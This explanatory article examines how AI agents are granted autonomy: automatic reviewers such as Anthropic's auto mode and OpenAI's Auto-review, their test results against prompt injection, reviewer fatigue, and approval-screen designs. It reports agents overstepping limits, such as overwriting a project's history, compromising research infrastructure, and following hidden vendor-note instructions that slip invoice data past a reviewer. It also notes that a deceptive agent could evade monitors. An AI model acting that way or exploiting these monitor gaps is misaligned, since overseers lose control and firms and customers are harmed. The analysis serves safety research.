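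Trębacz and colleagues give the decision to that second agent, a separate model, because they say an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat the boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer, which has no other job, considers the user's request, the firm's security policy and the likely damage, and returns a decision with its reasons. It can also look up missing information, though it rarely does.

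Codex stopped to ask the user about only three of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot. Of those actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, which fits OpenAI's estimate that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often.

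| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that go to review | Those outside the first two tiers, such as shell commands and web requests | Those that need to cross the sandbox boundary or otherwise need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Those, plus the agent's visible comments and relevant tool results |
| What the reviewer does not receive | The agent's comments, its reasoning and tool results | The agent's hidden reasoning |
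| When refusals pile up | Three in a row or 20 in a session bring in a person | Three in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn |

OpenAI's reviewer could read the packaging supplier's letter and recognise a genuine change of bank, but it could also mistake a forged letter for a real one. OpenAI gives its reviewer more evidence and accepts a higher risk that it will be deceived, while Anthropic gives its reviewer less evidence to lower that risk.

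Auto-review depends heavily on where the sandbox ends. If the firm put the payment system inside it, the agent could pay any invoice without review. If almost every action needed permission, most of the requests the reviewer checked would be harmless. OpenAI advises customers in that position to move the sandbox's boundary rather than teach the reviewer to approve those requests.

### The March and April tests

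In Anthropic's March test, the full two-stage classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company.

At these rates, if the classifier reviewed 10,000 actions and 10 of them were harmful, it would block about 40 harmless actions, catch about eight harmful ones and miss two. Only one block in six would prevent harm, but after a false alarm the agent usually needs just one more attempt. The first stage alone would catch about nine of the ten harmful actions, but it would also block around 850 harmless ones. By adding the second stage, Anthropic accepts missing roughly one more harmful action in exchange for about 810 fewer false alarms.

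Review this cheap can pay for itself even when harmful actions do little damage. At the same rate of one harmful action in 1,000, a clerk who costs €3 per review and misses half the harmful actions is worth paying only if the average harmful action would cost more than €6,000. If an automatic review costs one cent and misses 17%, the threshold falls to about €12, ignoring false alarms. The one-cent price is an assumption, but at ten times that price the threshold would still be about €120.

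The miss rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. With nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes harm that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrote the project's history. In another, the user had once approved a similar action. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

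When the finance manager clicks "approve" on a payment, the click is the firm's consent. An automatic reviewer can't give that consent, so it has to infer what the manager would have said, often from a short message written before anyone knew the question would come up. More capable models may guess better, but some requests don't include enough information to tell. Anthropic has since removed this guesswork for the most dangerous category of actions. The August version of auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an untrusted outside destination, whatever the user seems to have asked for. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

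OpenAI's April figures come mostly from invented cases, because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included attacks that deleted or altered data, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the missed cases not serious enough to block. Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreaching actions, compared with 17% for Anthropic's reviewer, but a developer's invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the two figures don't show which reviewer is better.

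To measure false alarms, OpenAI tested Auto-review on requests that its staff had approved in March, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that staff would approve. The result is weaker evidence of safety, because Trębacz and colleagues themselves argue that users approve commands they don't understand. If staff wrongly approved some harmful requests, a reviewer that also approved them would score higher.

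### The August tests

Anthropic published further tests in August, alongside a controlled study in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. In one of these tests, a two-week trial, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on the unseen attacks is more convincing, because the overall figure includes some attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier.

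Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, tested prompt injection on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each:

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no approval checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Full Access | 19.03% |

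Anthropic presents the zero as a success for auto mode, but its models resisted nearly every attack without it, so the reviewer had few attacks left to stop. The Codex results are better evidence that an automatic reviewer helps, because attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as with Full Access. The test doesn't show which company's product is safer, because Anthropic commissioned it, Trajectory Labs left out the safeguards built into each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had already released a newer version of Auto-review when the results appeared.

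A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a system will block new ones. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on August 26 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that worked against Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs.

Anthropic also had a model grade the damage, from 0 to 10, in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for.

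Of these comparisons, only this one measures harm in ordinary work, but the users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for important changes to live systems, so users who followed that advice would have put riskier work in the manual group. The comparison also leaves out sessions that nobody flagged, so it doesn't measure how often each mode produced a flagged session. Auto mode may well have prevented harm, but the gap of 3.9 percentage points doesn't measure how much.

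### One model judging another

In both products the reviewer is a language model from the same company as the agent it checks. Two models that learned from similar data may make the same mistake. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, the reviewer may too, and giving it separate instructions won't help. Bengio and colleagues wanted a checker that pursued no goals of its own, whereas OpenAI's reviewer is another agent with a narrower task.

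The companies argue that the reviewer only needs to be less exposed than the agent to what misled it, not smarter. This works fairly well for a hijacked or overeager agent, because the reviewer hasn't spent hours trying to finish the job and, in Anthropic's design, never receives the web page that carried the attack. It works less well for an agent deliberately hiding its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against such a model, which could write a request that looks innocent or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

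*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, suggests that reviewers that see only an agent's actions may also catch less as agents improve. Harm can also be spread over many steps that each look acceptable. For long tasks, OpenAI has built a second monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, though this monitor is also a model.

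Neither company offers a guarantee. Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and OpenAI found in its own tests that people and AI systems could mislead Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused. Ordinary security software follows fixed rules and gives the same answer every time, whereas a model can judge requests that no rule covers, but nobody can list in advance the cases it will get wrong. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make agents safe, but he worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. An accident may happen once in thousands of actions, but an attacker who finds a weakness can keep using it.

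Unattended operation therefore needs enforced limits as well as a reviewer. If the reviewer misses two harmful actions in ten, the firm's loss depends on what those two can affect, and a cap such as the €1,000 balance keeps the loss small.

These doubts haven't slowed adoption. By late April, most of OpenAI's internal use of the Codex desktop app ran under Auto-review, measured by the amount of text processed. On August 14, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

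## The case for setting autonomy action by action

Anthropic advises checking high-stakes changes personally and leaving the rest to an automatic reviewer, which gives one agent different amounts of autonomy for different actions. Supporters of a third position think autonomy should be set this way as a general rule. The invoice agent would look up orders and pay small bills from known suppliers without asking, but it would ask before sending €8,400 to a new bank account. Its autonomy would depend on how much harm the action could do, whether it could be undone, and how well the agent had handled similar actions before.

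*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always ask for approval before taking irreversible actions, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, and that actions get more scrutiny when they are expensive, affect other people or are new to the agent. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe how software can apply such a policy. The software checks each proposed action first against rules that block dangerous actions, then against rules that approve low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. Designers write these rules by sorting actions according to reversibility and impact. If the categories are too coarse, the rules block safe actions, but very fine categories make the rules burdensome to keep up to date.

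Requiring approval for whole categories of action gives some odd results. Nobody can unsend an email, but few firms would want a manager to approve every message asking a supplier for a delivery date. A firm deciding which irreversible actions need approval has to weigh the possible harm against the time and effort of asking.

### From declining to answer to asking first

In papers from 1957 and 1970, Chow worked on an early version of this problem, asking when a machine that sorts items into classes should decline to answer. Suppose declining is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer. The machine should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 80%, because at exactly 80% the expected harm from answering equals the harm from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this rule doesn't require an exact probability. Once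 the chance is known to be over 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied similar reasoning to software that acts for its user. His LookOut program read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each outcome and had the program choose the option with the highest expected value. For example, suppose a right guess is worth 1, a wrong guess 0, and a question 0.8 whether or not the user wants a meeting. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%. An unwanted window is more bothersome when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher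 then.

Chow's rule doesn't consider how good the second opinion is. In "learning to defer", researchers train a system to compare its own chance of being right with a human expert's. The system hands over a case when the expert's chance is at least as high, so a system that is 60% sure keeps the case if the expert would be right 55% of the time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace this work from Chow to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues and a training method that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020.

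*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to agents built on language models, which can stay silent, ask, offer a draft or act. Its calculation accounts for interruptions, lost privacy and the effort of undoing mistakes. It also bars an agent from taking an action outside the system if the agent doesn't know whether it has authorisation, however large the expected benefit. The agent may still ask for authorisation.

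### When a question is worth its cost

The test for reviewing every invoice can also be applied to one action at a time. Let *p* and *L* now be the chance of harm and the loss for a single proposed action, *c* the cost of interrupting the reviewer, and *r* the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action (1 − *m* in the earlier test). On average a question prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so asking is worthwhile when

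*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The agent can therefore ask about one payment and not the next.

Suppose a coding agent proposes a command with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10,000 of damage, an expected loss of $10, and interrupting an engineer for approval costs $1. If the engineer catches 17% of harmful commands, asking prevents an average of $1.70 of damage, which is more than the interruption costs. If the engineer catches only 5%, asking prevents $0.50, which is less. The break-even catch rate is 10%. In both cases most of the expected loss remains, so a better reviewer or a limit on the damage would help more than asking more often.

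Reviewers also refuse good actions. If *f* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses and *B* is the cost of each such refusal, asking pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*.

If the engineer with the 17% catch rate also refuses 1% of harmless commands, and each refusal wastes $50 of work, the extra cost is about $0.50 per command and the net benefit falls to $0.20. If the engineer refuses 2%, asking for approval costs more than it saves. Even a low rate of wrong refusals matters here because harmless commands outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1.

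The table below applies the simpler rule to the invoice office. The probabilities are invented, the clerk catches half of the harmful actions, and each question costs €3.

| Proposed action | Chance of harm | Loss | Value of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a known supplier about a delivery | 1 in 1,000 | €100 | €0.05 | No |
| Pay €400 to a known account | 1 in 1,000 | €400 | €0.20 | No |
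| Pay €8,400 to a known account | 1 in 1,000 | €8,400 | €4.20 | Yes |
| Pay €8,400 to a new account | 1 in 20 | €8,400 | €210 | Yes |

Reversibility matters because it reduces the loss from a mistake. If the bank could recover 90% of a mistaken payment, the loss on the third action would be €840. The value of asking would fall to €0.42, so the agent could pay without asking.

The burden a question puts on a user depends on more than the time it takes to answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Its measure of user burden gave extra weight to questions that were hard to read or not worth asking, for example because the agent could have looked up the answer. Without a limit, agents asked 2.84 questions per session. Limits of one to three questions reduced the burden by 36–73%, and the agents kept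 86–94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions, so many of their questions added little. But the limit didn't apply to confirmations that company policy required, so this result applies more to questions about what a customer wants than to approval of dangerous actions.

### Reviewers who tire

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but approval fatigue can lower it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules gave the clear cases a risk score from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

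This reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests, *ℓ*, reaches a capacity, *C*. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is down to 20% by the 65th request, and the formula allows for no recovery. Dangerous actions can get through because the software never asks about them or because the tired reviewer approves them. A lower threshold makes the first kind of miss rarer and the second more common. Turan tried a range of thresholds for three reviewers:

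| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row of the table, asking about every action is less safe than asking about only some. This is a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan states that the result follows directly from the assumption about fatigue. With a capacity of 125, the same reviewer would catch everything, and asking about every action would be safest. The table also gives little support for asking very rarely, since even the reviewer who tires most easily does best when asked to approve 64% of the actions. An ordinary workday would include more routine actions, so the best share would probably be lower.

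Turan also simulated an attacker who wears out the reviewer with harmless actions and hides one malicious action among them. When the reviewer had to check about 88% of the harmless actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the reviewer had to check about 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, the chance of success was about 80% under either policy.

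Real reviewers get worse over time, but not always in the way Turan assumes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The radiologists raised more false alarms as the morning went on, whereas Turan assumes that tired reviewers approve too much. In the rule for asking, an increase in false alarms raises *f* and doesn't necessarily lower *r*.

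Two research groups have built systems that adjust to a tiring expert. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and sends the expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which Turan builds on, models experts who improve during a warm-up and then tire. In its tests, sharing the cases between the AI and the expert worked better than giving them all to either one. Both groups used simulated experts. To use Mou and colleagues' method at an approval gate, someone would also have to find out which approvals were mistakes, and firms often learn that late or never.

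### What users do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed.

People gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

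The figures fit that explanation, but Anthropic acknowledges others. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. Interrupting works better for some actions than for others, since a user can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program but not halfway through a bank transfer.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October to over 45 minutes in January. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

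To study its customers' agents, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a search or sending a message, and had Claude classify them:

- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones.
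- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

If the last figure is right, requiring human approval for every irreversible action would mean about 80 requests per 10,000 actions, which many firms could manage. But Anthropic couldn't link these calls into sessions, so it would have missed a series of reversible steps that together did lasting damage. Claude also sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is an upper limit. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the work before they release it.

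Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its study of how people use agents found that users move away from step-by-step approval, but it didn't measure how much harm followed, so it can't show that they are right to do so.

The right amount of autonomy may also depend on who gives the instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from someone new to the subject set off about five actions, and each from an expert about 12. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate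 knowledge or better. A novice may be less able to notice that the agent has gone wrong, so a single setting would probably suit neither novices nor experts.

### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also stop on its own to consult the user. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, gathered diagnostic information or test results in 21%, asked about a vague request in 13%, needed a password or other access in 12%, and requested approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. Claude Code mostly stopped for advice or information, and an agent that often does this may still fail to stop before a dangerous action.

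*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when they should. It used 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differed in a single detail. In one version the agent should do the job, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for example because two records contradict each other. An agent had to get both versions right to pass, so one that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should act and held back correctly in 59.1% of the cases where they should not. The test predates today's leading models, which may do better.

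The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of those that only required a report. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 28%. The packaging supplier's new bank account is a problem of that kind. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the information that should have stopped it. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

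Based on these results, a firm can welcome an agent's own questions but shouldn't let them replace its list of actions that need approval.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues want an outside body to check how much autonomy an agent has. They propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent along with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. A government agency, non-profit or company would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the results supported the case. A change to the agent's tools or environment could invalidate the certificate, so if the firm connected its invoice agent to a new payment system, the developer might have to renew it.

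The tests would use Feng and colleagues' "assisted evaluations", which measure an agent's autonomy by adding user involvement round by round until the agent succeeds. A standby user, human or AI, helps the agent when it asks and keeps a record. The record shows which of the five user roles the helper played. Confirming that an agent belongs at the lowest level takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

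A certificate sets one maximum level of autonomy for the whole agent, while the invoice agent needs different levels for emails and payments. A firm could use the certificate as an upper limit and set its own rules for individual actions within it. But a lower level of autonomy isn't always safer. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can earn money for itself once a user gives simple approval, and they consider it about as risky as one that needs no approval.

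### Who sets the numbers

The rule for asking depends on accurate estimates. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed known probabilities, which are usually unavailable in real problems. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. In the example of the $10,000 command, suppose the real chance of harm is 1 in 100 but the firm believes it is 1 in 10,000. At a catch rate of 17%, the firm values a question at $0.17 and doesn't ask, although the question is worth $17.

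The chance of harm also depends on more than the action itself. An attacker can make an ordinary action dangerous, as when a fraudster sends a convincing notice of a new bank account. Earlier steps can do the same. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file.

Even with the same information, reviewers may disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance, and label all 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a firm would still have to decide whose tolerance for risk to adopt.

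Horvitz let either users or designers set the values, which worked well for a calendar program because the user bore most of the harm from a mistake. With agents, the person who sets the values may not be the one who is harmed. A developer in a hurry notices every interruption, but customers bear much of the harm if their data leaks. If the developer counts only the firm's losses, the agent will ask too rarely.

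### Taking autonomy back

If an agent earns autonomy through a good record, it should lose some when the record gets worse. Several proposals make losing autonomy easier than gaining it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level for each skill. Raising a level requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but the system lowers it automatically when quality drops. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) also lets only a person raise a level, while software may lower it after a severe decline. The paper does not specify how ordinary results should change a level. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, and would demote an agent if its test results worsened, for example after a change of model.

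These are mostly designs on paper. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) reviews earlier work on access control, trust and autonomy levels and finds no policy for moving a running agent between levels as its condition changes. The paper specifies such a policy and tests how it behaves.

There is less evidence about whether people withdraw autonomy in practice. Anthropic's figures show that automatic approval rises with experience, but not how many users later switched it off. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its agents after they compromised its research infrastructure in July, so companies sometimes withdraw autonomy, at least after serious harm. Automatic demotion also works only if someone or something detects the failure, and if the action is irreversible, the first failure may already do too much harm.

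### Easy cases and hard ones

A good record is mainly evidence about similar actions. Suppose the invoice agent makes 2,400 payments in a year without a mistake. If errors are independent and equally likely on every payment, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1 in 800. But if only five of those payments went to new bank accounts, the same method shows only that the error rate for new accounts is below about 45%. The firm has good reason to let the agent pay known suppliers without human approval, but it has almost no evidence about how the agent handles the payments most likely to be fraudulent.

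Granting autonomy skill by skill helps only if the skills are narrow enough. "Paying invoices" would be too broad, because it combines the 2,395 easy payments with the five hard ones. Liu and colleagues also found that models that completed the normal version of a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly on the altered version. An agent given more autonomy for finishing its work may therefore be no better at recognising when to stop. The firm could test this by planting invoices with forged bank details among the real ones and counting how many the agent tried to pay, while a person still had to approve each payment to a new account.

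## How well people catch harmful actions they are asked to approve

The firm could also use planted invoices to measure how good its human approver is. Whether asking for approval is worthwhile depends on the catch rate *r*, which the examples so far have assumed. Psychologists were studying people who supervise machines decades before AI agents existed, and in 2026 several groups measured what people do when an agent asks for permission.

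### Why supervising a machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) gave several reasons why people are bad at monitoring industrial plants and aircraft. One is that, in laboratory studies, even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Making them respond regularly doesn't fix this, because operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

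People also lack knowledge of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to step in has no time for that. Similarly, a finance manager who gets a pop-up asking them to approve an €8,400 payment has read none of the emails and records that led up to it.

Besides the loss of unused skills, Bainbridge described a problem that practice can't solve. A company automates a decision because the computer makes it better than a person does, and then asks a person to check the computer. Bainbridge called this check "an impossible task" when the computer weighs more factors than the operator can follow, because the operator can then only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

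An approval gate avoids part of the attention problem because each request alerts the reviewer and the agent waits for an answer. But the reviewer usually has other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately, and explained both in terms of attention. Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its reliability warrants, and it occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias means following a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it.

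Alberdi and colleagues (2009) doubted that complacency always explains these errors. They argued that many of them come from how people make decisions under uncertainty, and that how someone uses a computer's help depends on the case, the person's skills and the system's design. If they are right, telling reviewers to be more careful will achieve little. Someone who has seen 200 harmless requests in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

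### One dangerous command

In the largest of the new experiments, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

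The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As a second check after auto mode, these testers would have stopped six of the 116 commands it let through, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed than on the rest, so the two checks had some of the same weaknesses.

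The testers' catch rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. For the $10,000 command in the earlier example, asking was worthwhile only at a catch rate above 10%. By that measure, it was worth asking early in the session but not an hour or two later.

The testers lost nothing by approving a harmful command. A tester who assumed that the vendor's practice environment contained nothing valuable had little reason to refuse a deletion, and may have wanted to finish and get paid. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously harmful. Subtler ones would be harder to catch in any setting.

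The decline may also have more than one cause. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the dangerous prompt's position at random. If it didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. It also doesn't report what share of harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment, although that rate was 0.4% in the March test. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the product that performed better.

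So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a finance manager would catch a fraud. But ordinary developers would have to catch several times as many harmful commands like these as the testers did to match auto mode. If the manager did catch only 13.6% of frauds, the firm that relied on approval alone would lose an average of about €7,260 per attempted €8,400 fraud, while the firm that capped the agent's account would lose at most €1,000.

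### What approval rates show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, but it is weak evidence, because a reviewer who refused only harmful requests would approve 99.9% if one in 1,000 were harmful. Harmful requests probably make up far less than the 3% that users refuse, so most refusals must have other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different method.

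The approval rate is more worrying when combined with the catch rate. If ten of 10,000 requests were harmful, users would refuse about 300 requests in total. If they caught harmful requests at the same rate as the testers, they would refuse only one or two of the ten.

Many users also use standing rules to approve actions in advance, as some of OpenAI's staff did. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

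People describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

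These practitioners may be more attentive than Anthropic's testers because they were describing their own projects, or they may overrate themselves. About 77% say they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% say they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort as long as dangerous requests show one of these signs.

### When a harmless step completes a forbidden sequence

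A harmful action can look harmless in a request for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile the firm's supplier invoices and email only the totals to the outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

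Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The email breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

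A reviewer who sees only the next step can't catch a violation that builds up over several steps, except by luck. A full log contains the evidence, but the reviewer has to work out which earlier steps matter. The researchers therefore designed a screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that quotes the user's original restriction and names the exact file and recipient. It states the combined effect above the buttons: the attachment contains raw invoice rows, and this action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the logged events behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

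To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each shown a different screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests, which gave 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | What it displayed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
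| Exact action | The description and the precise details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | All of that, the user's restriction and every earlier event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. Comparing the Ledger with the log tests the Ledger's own idea, because both screens contained the same information. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The Ledger probably helps, but 20 people per screen are too few to be sure, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. When violations depended on a chain of several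 earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 with each screen.

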